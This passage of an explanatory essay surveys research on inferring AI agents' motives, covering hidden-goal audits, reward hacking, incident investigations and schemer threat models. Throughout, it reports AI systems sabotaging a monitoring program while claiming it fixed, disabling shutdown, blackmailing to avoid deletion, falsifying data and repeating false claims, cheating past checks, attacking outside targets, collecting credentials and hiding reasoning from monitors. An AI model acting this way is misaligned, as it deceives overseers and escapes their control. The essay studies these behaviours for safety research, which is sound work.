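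People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, researchers therefore had AI agents investigate the same model. An agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which look for meaningful patterns in a network's internal activity. One agent suspected from this activity that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed it by testing the model. Single agents found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, often failing because they fixated on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agents, so these rates may somewhat overstate the agents' ability.

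Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test with 56 models. They chose 14 behaviours, such as a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or excessive praise for Anthropic's researchers. They planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI investigator then examined each model and submitted ten guesses about the planted behaviour, succeeding if any one was correct.

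The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation. The best additional tool, which had the model continue many fragments of plain text outside the usual chat format, raised this to 58.0%. In that setting, a model may reveal things that it conceals as an assistant. A similar tool had the model write the user's side of a conversation. This exposed the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers, because it wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic.

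Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% of the time with the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and received the more effective training against confession. Confessions could also mislead. When the researchers altered internal activity to make models more honest, the models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator's success fell to 22.3%.

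An agent that does not hide its goal should be easier to catch. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic without training them to escape detection. One was asked to repair a program that monitored AI systems for dangerous behaviour. It made the program's detection functions return nothing and reported that the program was fixed. A researcher examined the three saboteurs and two harmless models with an AI auditor's help and identified all five correctly within two hours.

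Working alone, the AI auditor recognised only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they meant to commit sabotage, but this evidence was lost when the system averaged and summarised about 2,100 transcripts. The harmless models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs stand out less. A goal can therefore remain unidentified even when somebody has the transcript that reveals it.

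A newer method may help reveal goals that appear only in rare circumstances. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes giving a model a small amount of extra training on a fixed set of prompts and answers. In controlled tests, this brought out planted behaviours even when the auditors did not know what triggered them. Nobody has yet compared it with the other methods.

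Auditors can sometimes find goals that researchers have planted in a model, but it is uncertain whether they could also find goals that arise unplanned. The researchers choose a goal they can describe in a sentence, plant it with a short burst of specialised training and tell the auditors that there may be something to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that such training changes a small and readable part of the network, whereas a goal that developed over a whole training run might be spread more widely. An unplanned goal might also be hard to put into words, and auditors would have no known answer against which to check their findings.

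A clean audit is therefore only weak evidence that a model has no hidden goal. If one model in five had a hidden goal, and an audit found such goals 42% of the time and never raised a false alarm, about one in eight of the models that passed would still have one. The one-in-five figure is invented, and the 42% detection rate may not apply to unplanned goals.

### The goblins

Training can give a model a tendency that nobody chose, as happened with OpenAI's models. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%, and later models mentioned goblins and gremlins even more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company found the cause.

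At the time, ChatGPT offered an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. OpenAI compared answers to the same training tasks and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for sounding nerdy tended to be higher for answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused the models' own writing as training material. A search of such material for GPT-5.5 also found unusually many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

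For several months, OpenAI's models had a tendency that the company had unknowingly rewarded, and that appeared well outside the setting where it had been useful. This makes it more plausible that other unplanned tendencies exist. OpenAI noticed this one because an odd word is easy to see and count. A slight preference for one kind of software design over another could affect far more of an agent's work without anyone noticing.

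But the goblins are poor evidence for unknown goals in any stronger sense. Nobody has reported a model steering a conversation towards goblins or giving up anything to mention them. A verbal habit that training rewarded explains all the published facts. Researchers found this ordinary explanation once they could examine the rewards, which is a reason not to rush to conclusions about stranger cases such as ColonistOne's letters.

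### Could anything disprove an unknown goal?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that theories about hidden motives can fit any behaviour. They were answering a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods will give AIs alien goals. They write that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be generous or might be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody takes the plot seriously without specific evidence. They also point out that people use AIs in millions of varied situations and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting against humanity.

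The objection is right about explanations that people supply after the event. Someone who attributes ROME's mining to an unknown goal could have said, had there been no mining, that ROME was biding its time, so neither outcome supports the explanation. The comparison with colleagues is less convincing, because we have long experience of colleagues and know that hardly any of them are poisoners. We have much less experience of AI agents, especially in situations where misbehaving would gain them a lot. Good behaviour in everyday use is evidence against goals that would affect behaviour there, but only weak evidence against other goals.

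To make the hypothesis testable, its supporters need to name a goal, or at least a kind of goal, and predict a choice that the task, the expected score and known habits would not explain. The maze experiment worked because the researchers separated the cheese from the corner. If ROME mined to get money, it should mine less when the coins go to an account it cannot use. An agent with a goal of staying in operation should be willing to do its task less well to keep running, even when it believes nobody is scoring it.

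Researchers can also test for an unidentified goal by blocking what the agent is doing and seeing how it responds. If ROME kept repeating the failed command, that would suggest a routine. If it instead found several ways to reach the same unexplained result, that would make a goal more likely and help researchers identify it.

A concealed goal is harder to test for, because an agent that recognises the test can behave well until the test ends. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how easily audits can be told apart from real use, with higher scores for more convincing audits. Ordinary automated audits for reward hacking scored 4.6%. Giving the auditor real instructions, tools and code raised the score to 32.8%. The more realistic audits did not significantly change how often the models cheated, so these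 models were probably not cheating much less just because the original audits looked artificial.

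## How far can a motive be inferred from behaviour?

When researchers plant a goal in a model, they can check an inferred motive against it. An ordinary agent has no known goal to check against, and its behaviour usually fits several motives. More observations of the same kind do not necessarily help to tell those motives apart.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and produces behaviour. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell instead started from an agent's behaviour and asked which rewards would make that behaviour the best choice. For any behaviour, many different rewards meet this condition.

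In an invented example, an agent in a corridor of three squares always moves right until it reaches the right-hand end, where it stays. On each step it collects the reward of the square it is on, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9.

| What the agent might want | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be at the right-hand end | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| To be at the right-hand end, or failing that in the middle | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
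| To get away from the left-hand end | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moving right is the best choice in the first three rows. For example, if the agent likes the middle square a little, staying there forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, while moving on is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5. If the agent wants nothing, moving right is no worse than any other choice, so that row also fits the behaviour.

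Behaviour is optimal if, in every situation, the agent's action brings at least as much expected long-run reward as any alternative. This requirement is a set of inequalities, so a range of rewards satisfies it, always including the case where every reward is zero.

Lengthening the corridor might separate these possibilities, whereas watching the agent cross the same corridor more times would not. An agent that wanted the old end square would stop there, while one that wanted distance from the left would keep going. Researchers ran a similar test when they moved the cheese away from the corner of the maze.

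Ng and Russell assumed that the agent chooses well. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They split an explanation of behaviour into what the agent wants and how it turns its wants into actions. If an observer may assume any flaw in how the agent acts on its wants, any behaviour is consistent with any want. The agent in the corridor might choose well and want to go right, or it might always choose what is worst for it and want to go left.

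The perverse explanation is hardly more complicated, although it sounds absurd. Mathematically, it reverses the signs of the reward and the choice rule, so a preference for simple explanations does not rule it out. Longer corridors don't help either, because both explanations predict the same move everywhere.

To infer an agent's motive, observers need some knowledge that does not come from the behaviour itself. They can reasonably assume that training does not produce agents that reliably undermine their own goals, since such agents would score badly. Training records can rule out more of the possible motives. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour behind the attack. This makes a learned habit a more likely explanation than it would be for an agent whose training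 history is unknown.

If we define a motivation by the behaviour it predicts, two explanations that agree in every situation hardly differ. The difference starts to matter when the agent changes. A coding agent that cheats because its judgement is poor should cheat less as it becomes more capable, while one that cheats because it wants to pass should cheat more skilfully.

### Mistakes that look like motives

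The difference between bad judgement and bad intent comes up in most investigations of misbehaviour. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay by researchers who want to develop "model forensics", calls a harmful act misalignment if the agent knew the act went against the user's intention and did it anyway, and a mistake if the agent did not realise it was causing harm. The essay lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more innocent explanation.

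In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 invented web search results after testers inserted false, defamatory material about Anthropic into its search. Closer inspection showed that the model had taken the material for an attack and had been trained to ignore such attacks, though its behaviour looked like deception on the company's behalf. In another case, DeepSeek R1 underperformed on a mathematics test after reading documentation about what would happen if it scored too well. It had often read the documentation as an instruction to do badly.

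Other cases are less clear. Models solving mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even when told to leave it alone. They stopped once researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the problems. The essay attributes the behaviour to confusion. But the clarification also indicated what a grader would probably want, so a reward-seeker would have stopped too.

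The essay also counts Claude Mythos Preview's overly aggressive ways of completing tasks as benign, because they came from an eagerness to achieve the user's goals that outweighed the risks. That eagerness may be less sinister than plotting, but it is still a motive. The essay chose its ten cases to show that innocent explanations are common, so we can't use them to estimate how common such explanations are.

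### The same act under different beliefs

A motive leads to action only through the agent's beliefs, and Bayes' rule shows how much this can matter. The rule multiplies the probability an observer gave each explanation beforehand by the probability of the observed act if that explanation were true, then scales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose an agent gives up its own score to help others, as some of the Hugging Face agents agreed to do. The numbers in this table are invented.

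| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of the sacrifice | Probability after | Chance if the agent thinks its score is lost | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.4 | 0.47 |
| Learned helping | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Hidden goal | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.3 | 0.07 |

If a reward-seeker has the lower chance of making the sacrifice, the three products are 0.05, 0.20 and 0.03. They add up to 0.28, so the probability of learned helping is 0.20/0.28, or about 0.71. The sacrifice therefore looks like good evidence of a helpful disposition, unless the agent thinks it has already failed and so loses nothing by helping. If that belief raises a reward-seeker's chance of making the sacrifice to 0.4, reward-seeking and learned helping become equally probable.

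An observer who can't tell what the agent believed has to average over the possible beliefs. If an agent with any motive had an even chance of thinking its score was lost, a reward-seeker's chance of making the sacrifice is 0.25, and the probabilities are about 0.35, 0.56 and 0.08.

For simplicity, the example keeps the other chances fixed, but an agent that likes helping would also give up a lost run more readily. If its chance of doing so rose from 0.5 to 0.8, learned helping would again be the most probable motive, at 0.58 against 0.36 for reward-seeking. So an observer cannot infer the motive from the sacrifice alone, and needs to know what the agent believed and how each kind of agent would act on that belief. *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, a post from a team at the UK AI Security Institute, similarly argues that researchers need to model how AIs make decisions to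 test theories of misalignment.

More sacrifices would strengthen the case only if they were reasonably independent. Two independent sacrifices by agents that had not given up on their scores would raise the probability of learned helping to about 0.88. But agents that read the same message board saw the same rumours about the grader, so a second sacrifice among them would raise it by less.

### Changing one thing at a time

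An experiment can separate two explanations only if they predict different results. The table shows what each explanation predicts would happen to an agent's cheating or extra work if researchers changed only one condition. The predictions are rough because each explanation has several versions.

| Change | Reward-seeking | Habit, role or peers | Low demand | Unknown goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task becomes possible | Less cheating | Less, if being stuck was the cue | Less during the task, perhaps more after it | Continues when there is an opportunity |
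| The agent believes there is no grader | Much less | About the same | About the same | About the same, or more |
| The budget shrinks | Only what helps the score continues | About the same until the run ends | Much less | Continues at the expense of the task |
| There are no peers | About the same, unless peers affect the score | Less helping and copying | About the same | About the same, unless the goal involves peers |
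| The agent believes nobody is watching, but a grader still scores it | The same, or more | About the same | About the same | More, if the agent was hiding the goal |

In most rows, at least two explanations remain possible, so a single test will rarely be enough. For example, removing the grader should distinguish reward-seeking from the other explanations, but distinguishing a habit from an unknown goal would take another test, such as cutting the budget.

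The most thoroughly tested change is making the task possible. In Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' office tasks, agents took far fewer forbidden shortcuts when the official procedure worked. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a finer test with the model Kimi K2 Thinking. The agent had to add an automatic check to some software and save its work, but the check blocked the save because the code already contained many errors. In 13% of runs, the agent broke its instructions and got round the check instead of fixing the errors. It often mentioned in its traces how much work the repairs would be.

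The researchers reasoned that if Kimi was avoiding work, it should cheat less when there were fewer errors. Its workaround rate did fall smoothly as they removed errors. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have said that the errors didn't need fixing when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did. They concluded that Kimi was being lazy. Laziness does not appear in the table, and the researchers might not have tested for it if they hadn't seen signs of it in the traces.

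They also checked whether the agent would hide what it had done. It could choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, and a narrow review would miss the workaround. It did not choose the narrow review more often after cheating. The essay treats this as weak evidence of innocence, since the agent may have recognised that it was being tested, found the choice confusing, or been willing to cheat but not to hide it.

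Researchers have only partly tested the effect of the grader. Højmark and colleagues found that changing what o3 believed its grader wanted changed whether it kept a promise, but they did not convince o3 that there was no grader.

Vaid compared agents with and without teammates and found much more cheating once an agent had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, though some of the difference came from what the agents were told about the grader. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, adds evidence that agents may look for peers they have no reason to expect. OpenAI gave models very hard ExploitGym tasks and an unauthorised shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol speculated about other agents and whether it could contact them in 43% of sampled runs, compared with under 4% for Astra. For Sol, this looks like a learned expectation, which would continue after researchers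 removed the peers.

The budget test seems to be the least explored. Hugging Face agents with little budget left often volunteered for risky experiments, but recruiters had sought them out, so their willingness is weak evidence of what a smaller budget does by itself.

Changing whether models think they are being observed has produced mixed results. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reports that models behave covertly more often when researchers suppress the models' awareness of being tested, and less often when researchers add it. In the office tasks, by contrast, telling agents that someone was monitoring them did not reduce the number of shortcuts, though there were too few shortcuts to detect a small effect.

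Changes outside the table can be just as informative. According to the forensics essay, Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated flagrantly at puzzles, and prompts rarely stopped it. When the researchers had it play against a human, most of the cheating disappeared. A fixed habit of cheating at puzzles would not explain this change. The model may have thought cheating did no harm when nobody else was playing, or it may have expected a human opponent to object.

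### Investigating after an incident

In July 2026, METR proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. According to The Decoder, investigators would establish which models were involved, under what conditions and with what safeguards, and trace how the agents' reasoning developed. They would ask whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in training, checking whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and judge whether the company's remedies would address it.

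To find out what an agent would have done in other circumstances, investigators need the tests in the table, which require running the model again. METR also wants investigators to be able to interview staff. For the most thorough investigations, it suggests ablation tests, in which developers train a model without some of the data and see whether the behaviour still appears. An ablation test would be much better evidence of a learned habit than finding similar behaviour in old training runs, because it could show that the training affected the behaviour. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

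The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack was much narrower. Wijk and colleagues answered seven questions agreed with OpenAI. Six resembled METR's, and OpenAI had asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the attack. The questions did not cover whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators could describe the agents' reasons in detail, but because they could not run the main model, they could not test whether changing those reasons would have changed what the agents did.

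A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* praised the work but argued that the inquiry was not truly independent, because future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill.

Even with full access, investigators may find an incident hard to reproduce. The forensics essay recommends that companies save the complete history of messages and copies of the agent's files. If the agent used live websites, investigators can't rerun it under the same conditions, so the essay suggests having a language model imitate the websites' responses. For the Hugging Face agents, investigators would also have to imitate hundreds of other agents, all reacting to one another.

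### What reasoning traces can establish

Traces have been most useful for finding out what agents believed. The Hugging Face agents expected a grader to check how they had obtained their answers, which would have been very hard to guess from their commands. The forensics essay also argues that an automated monitor that could correctly answer any yes-or-no question about an agent would still not tell investigators which questions to ask. Few people would have thought to ask whether Claude Opus 4.5 believed it was under attack.

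A reason that appears in an agent's trace may have had little effect on what the agent did. The essay cites two experiments on models that blackmail people who threaten to delete them. Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the traces had a negligible effect on how often the models blackmailed. When Hopman and colleagues removed a line from the prompt that told the model to analyse its situation and what this meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%.

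The prompt evidently mattered a great deal, but Hopman and colleagues' result does not rule out self-preservation. The deleted line drew attention to the threat, and without that line even an agent that wanted to survive might do less to protect itself.

Traces have also become less informative in OpenAI's newest models. OpenAI tests this by having a second model read a trace and answer questions about what the agent did. This was harder with Astra's traces than with Sol's, mostly because Astra's were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared traces of similar length. On a set of health questions, however, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its traces gave reasons that seemed unrelated to the change. On impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary code organisation, whereas Sol was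 more likely to write that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI does not think this is necessarily deliberate concealment.

Astra can also control what it writes in its traces. OpenAI asked it which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else. Its trace described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and Astra then gave the right answer. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions about how to write them 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5.

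The model was following instructions, so this does not show that it disguises its reasoning on its own initiative. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning needed for a hard problem inside unrelated text. A reasoning trace is therefore better evidence about a plan that takes days to work out than about a quick decision, such as whether to answer another agent's message, because the model may be able to make a quick decision without writing anything relevant.

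In the Hugging Face attack, the agents' reasoning traces may have been more reliable than the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained tool results that agents had faked. All the fakes they found were small, obvious tests, though they could not rule out subtler ones. The agents made no similar effort to alter their reasoning traces.

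### Asking the agent

An agent that deceived someone during a task may continue to do so when asked about it afterwards, which is another weakness of relying on its explanation. Apollo Research tested Astra in a simulated study of AI welfare, and OpenAI included the results in its system card. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. In some follow-up conversations, Astra repeated its false claims to a human or did not correct them.

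When Apollo changed the prompt to explain how inaccurate data would harm the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. At the original rate, about 34 of those runs would have contained false labels, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Astra's behaviour evidently depended on what it had been told about the consequences, but the result doesn't show whether it cared about them or had learned which answer to give after such a warning.

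Honest agents can be wrong about themselves too. The Tencent agent that called itself Claude was probably mistaken about which model it was, and Szeider's agents reported less discomfort after using a tool that did nothing. An agent's explanation is most useful when it leads to a testable prediction. For example, if an agent wrote to researchers because it wanted corrections, as it says, it should write fewer letters once it has a reliable source of corrections.

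### When the agent suspects a test

Apollo found that Astra often suspected it was being tested. Astra wrote that it suspected this in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the high setting. Apollo had only three days to test Astra and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo had also cited test awareness as a reason it could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6.

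Models probably suspect that they are being tested more often than they write it down. Suspicion is also hard to correct for, because a suspicious agent does not always behave better. The forensics essay cites work by Lindner and colleagues in which Gemini models recognised that a test was designed to detect a particular kind of misconduct and then deliberately committed it. Such a model may misbehave because it thinks that is the point of the exercise.

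Astra's results in another test are ambiguous for this reason. The UK AI Security Institute gave it simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. In its traces, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it was sure that the targets were fake, the result is weak evidence of what it would do to real ones. But the institute notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated before going beyond what they were allowed to do. A model could therefore harm real targets while sincerely believing they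 are fake.

OpenAI tried to avoid artificial tests by using 54,218 real tasks that its employees had given to coding agents. It kept each conversation up to the final turn and had Sol and Astra each continue it with simulated tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 73 of Sol's continuations and 34 of Astra's. Astra showed signs of suspecting a test more often (9.6% against 2.8%), but when OpenAI left out every task where either model had voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

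This is better evidence than most tests provide, because people had needed the work done. However, OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the models' reasoning traces, and Astra's traces are less likely to contain incriminating information, so some of the improvement may come from what the traces omit. Even a real fall in the number of flags would be compatible with several motives, because the monitor flags conduct.

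### Looking inside the network

An agent's internal activity could provide a separate measure of what it believes, which its behaviour does not. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested this with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, which had to reach a marked square in mazes drawn as text, one move at a time. The researchers trained a small network to reconstruct the model's picture of the maze from its internal activity, including where it placed itself, the goal and the walls.

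About 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been the best move if the reconstructed map had been accurate, and in small and medium-sized mazes with few walls the figure was 88%. Someone who saw only the moves might have concluded that the model was not trying very hard to reach the goal, when it may have been trying with a faulty map.

The researchers also placed a useless key in some mazes. The model picked it up 17% of the time, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from games that keys lead to goals, though an observer might think it wanted keys.

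The reconstruction was rough, with about 70% of squares correct, so some wrong moves may have matched the map by chance. Most of the results are also correlations, which do not establish that the model used the map to choose its moves. The researchers had told the model its goal, so they could look for where the model located it, which is much easier than discovering an unknown goal.

A Google DeepMind team that studies models' internal workings has given up trying to understand models completely and now prefers methods that researchers can check on concrete tasks (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). Nanda points out that a simple way of altering internal activity worked better than more complex ones in Anthropic's research on test awareness.

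Knowing what a network represents would not show what drives its behaviour. The forensics essay warns that one part of a network may produce an action while another part represents disapproval of it. Finding disapproval would therefore not show that the action was a mistake, nor would finding a thought about reward show that the agent acted to get reward. Researchers need to change the internal activity and see whether the behaviour changes too. For example, when they suppressed Claude Fable 5's representation of its grader, the model's training reward fell.

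## What difference does the motive make to the risk and the remedy?

After an incident, a company usually has to respond before anyone has established why it happened, and the right response can depend on the reason. OpenAI found that some agents on the message board had stopped thinking about their own tasks and were collecting passwords and access that the group might use. One agent recovered 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and shared them.

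In a simpler, invented case, a coding agent that already has all the access it needs finds some passwords in an old file and copies them into its notes.

| Why it copied the passwords | What it would probably do with them | Response that addresses the cause |
|---|---|---|
| It expects them to help it score well | Use them if an honest attempt fails | Improve the grading, or guarantee the score |
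| Training rewarded collecting access | Often nothing | Stop rewarding the habit and retrain |
| Other agents asked for them | Pass them on | Teach agents whose instructions count |
| It had budget to spare | Look at whatever they open | Let it finish early, or give it less budget |
| It has a goal nobody has identified | Keep them until they serve that goal | Withdraw the agent and look for the goal |

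Changing the passwords makes sense whatever the motive, but it doesn't remove the cause. Training the agent not to copy passwords could work if the copying is just a habit. But a reward-seeker might learn only that graders dislike this kind of copying, and an agent with a hidden goal might learn to store passwords where nobody looks.

### How the dangers compare

Carlsmith considers schemers the most dangerous kind of agent because they work against attempts to find out what they want. A test that honestly offers reward can expose a reward-seeker that trusts the offer, but it's much harder to know what to offer a schemer. Developers could offer it a secure computing cluster to use as it liked, but the schemer might find the cluster useless for its goal or expect to gain far more by waiting.

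A schemer also plans further ahead. If no takeover is feasible for six months, a schemer still has reason to start preparing now, while an agent that cares only about its reward for a week's work gains nothing by preparing. Such an agent would even report another agent's preparations if that earned it reward. This difference shrinks as companies train agents on longer tasks. Carlsmith adds that even a modest goal can lead an agent to grab resources, such as a great deal of computing power to keep rechecking one mathematics problem.

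Carlsmith is especially worried that schemers would sabotage safety work long before they could take power. He compares software written to impress a supervisor who knows little about computers with software written to embezzle the company's money. The supervisor might miss the faults in either, but the second is designed to do harm. A reward-seeker would mostly produce work like the first program, while a schemer might produce both kinds. But a schemer also has reasons to avoid sabotage, because it would usually have to give up some reward and, if caught, would give researchers a real schemer to study. A cautious schemer might therefore hold back and, for a time, be about as safe as a reward-seeker.

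Redwood Research agrees that fitness-seekers, which aim at reward or something close to it, are safer than schemers. Their goals usually take few resources to satisfy, separate runs don't share a goal, and they tend to misbehave early and visibly because they can't delay. But Redwood also thinks fitness-seekers are more likely to arise than schemers and could still contribute to a catastrophe.

The most immediate danger is poor work that looks good. Companies increasingly use AI for research on AI safety, where mistakes are hard to detect. An agent that optimizes only for what people check will produce research that passes the checks, even if it is wrong. Research on making AI more capable suffers less, because researchers can soon test whether an idea works. AI capabilities could therefore advance faster than people learn to make AI safe.

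A fitness-seeker might also adopt a larger goal while it works, perhaps because its task was very ambitious, and spread that goal to others through shared notes. This needs to happen only once. If each run independently had a one-in-a-million chance of starting this spread, a company would have a 63% chance of at least one case in a million runs and a 99% chance in five million.

An agent that is satisfied by small rewards is also easy to bribe, so a person or another AI could recruit it by promising reward. A sufficiently capable fitness-seeker might decide that the surest way to secure its reward is to take control from the people who provide it.

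The Hugging Face agents made sacrifices for one another, which suggests that agents in separate runs may be less selfish than the theory predicts. This weakens one of Redwood's reasons for reassurance. Redwood expects similar behavior if companies train agents on the success of a whole deployment, because an agent might then treat all of the deployment's work as part of its own task.

An agent that acts out of habit is less dangerous in one respect, because it won't look for a new route when somebody blocks the old one. But every copy of the model has the same habits. If an agent copied passwords into a public file once in 10,000 runs, a company that ran it a million times a day would have about 100 leaks daily.

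Curiosity could be harmless or very dangerous, depending on how far ahead the agent looks. Carlsmith imagines a model that learned to follow its curiosity even when this meant being dishonest or harmful. If it cared only about the present episode, it would misbehave openly in a test, even knowing that training would then change it, and testers would catch it easily if they thought to run the right test. A model that wanted to satisfy its curiosity over all time would have a reason to hide this motive so that training wouldn't change it.

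Real agents may well have mixed motives. Carlsmith thinks the important question about such an agent is whether it is enough of a schemer to hide its aims, sabotage work or support a later takeover.

### Fixing the tasks and the grading

*ExploitGym* contained many tasks that were probably impossible, and earlier training had sometimes rewarded cheating. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of AI models on science benchmarks, suggests why such training encourages cheating. If the grader checks only the final answer, giving up scores nothing, so any guess with a chance of being right is better. The study proposes penalising bad methods as well as wrong answers, but has not tested whether this works. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that consider how an agent did a task and reward it for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

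These rewards are difficult to set well. Suppose a successful answer scores 1, reporting that a task is impossible scores 0.3, and cheating gets past the grader half the time. Cheating then scores 0.5 on average, so a reward-seeker still cheats. Raising the reward for a report to 0.6 makes reporting the better choice. But if the grader can't check the report, an agent with a 40% chance of solving a hard task honestly will also score higher by calling it impossible.

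Catching more cheats helps with both problems. If only one cheat in ten succeeds, a reward of 0.2 for reporting is enough, and the agent gains from abandoning a task only when its chance of solving it is below 20%. The best solution is to know which tasks are impossible, but nobody knows this for all of the *ExploitGym* tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also says that training is too large for the company to ensure that every task works as intended, and that the company sometimes wants an agent to take a clever shortcut.

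Better tasks and grading should still help with both habits and reward-seeking. In the office-task experiment, the Gemini models took far fewer shortcuts once they had an approved way to report an obstacle. But a reward-seeker would keep its motive and cheat again wherever it expected cheating to be rewarded. Redwood warns that repeatedly training against the misbehaviour people notice can favour agents that are better at hiding it. If the agent had a hidden goal, this remedy could leave the goal in place while removing the visible cheating, which may have been the only warning.

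### Giving the agent what it wants

If an agent wants high scores, developers could give them to it. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes doing this with any unintended preference that takes few resources to satisfy. Developers would guarantee the agent most of what it wanted on every task unless they caught it undermining their control, and could add a small bonus for good work. The essay compares such preferences to hunger, which a good person can feel but which would drive most people to lie or steal if they had no other way to eat.

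In an invented example, an agent expects to score 0.4 by working honestly. It thinks tampering with the grader would give it a 60% chance of scoring 1 and otherwise a score of 0, so tampering is worth 0.6. If developers promise it a reward of 0.95 for cooperating and it is 90% sure they will keep the promise, cooperation is worth about 0.86 and it has no reason to tamper. If it is only 50% sure, cooperation is worth about 0.48 and tampering is again the better choice. For this reason, Redwood wants developers to keep such promises even in experiments.

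Redwood acknowledges that an agent with a guaranteed score might try less hard, since the wish for reward may be what keeps it working after its code fails for the tenth time. It also acknowledges that developers may struggle to learn what an agent wants. The essay's author offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a $50 donation to charity and a 90% chance of getting whatever cheap thing it wanted most. In one trial the model reluctantly chose the donation, and in another it rejected both options and said it had no such preferences.

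The most serious drawback of satiation is that if an agent mostly wanted reward but also had a weaker wish for long-term power, it could act mainly on the wish for power once it had enough reward. Redwood doesn't expect satiation to restrain AIs that are far more powerful than people.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), a study of much simpler agents, supports the worry about effort. Its small reinforcement-learning agents could earn a limited amount of reward by relieving simulated needs. In both tasks tested, they did this and left the task unsolved, although solving it was the best strategy. A modest penalty for resetting the needs got them to do the task again. The comparison with Redwood's proposal is loose, because these agents learned to satisfy themselves during training, whereas Redwood would have developers satisfy an agent that had already learned to work.

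Redwood Research has also proposed, in *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, giving a model a harmless wish for a high score before reinforcement learning begins. If training then rewards cheating, it should strengthen this wish instead of a worse motive, much as a spillway carries excess water safely past a dam. Developers would satiate the wish once people were using the model. This would work only if the model still had good motives after training, and Redwood is unsure that it would.

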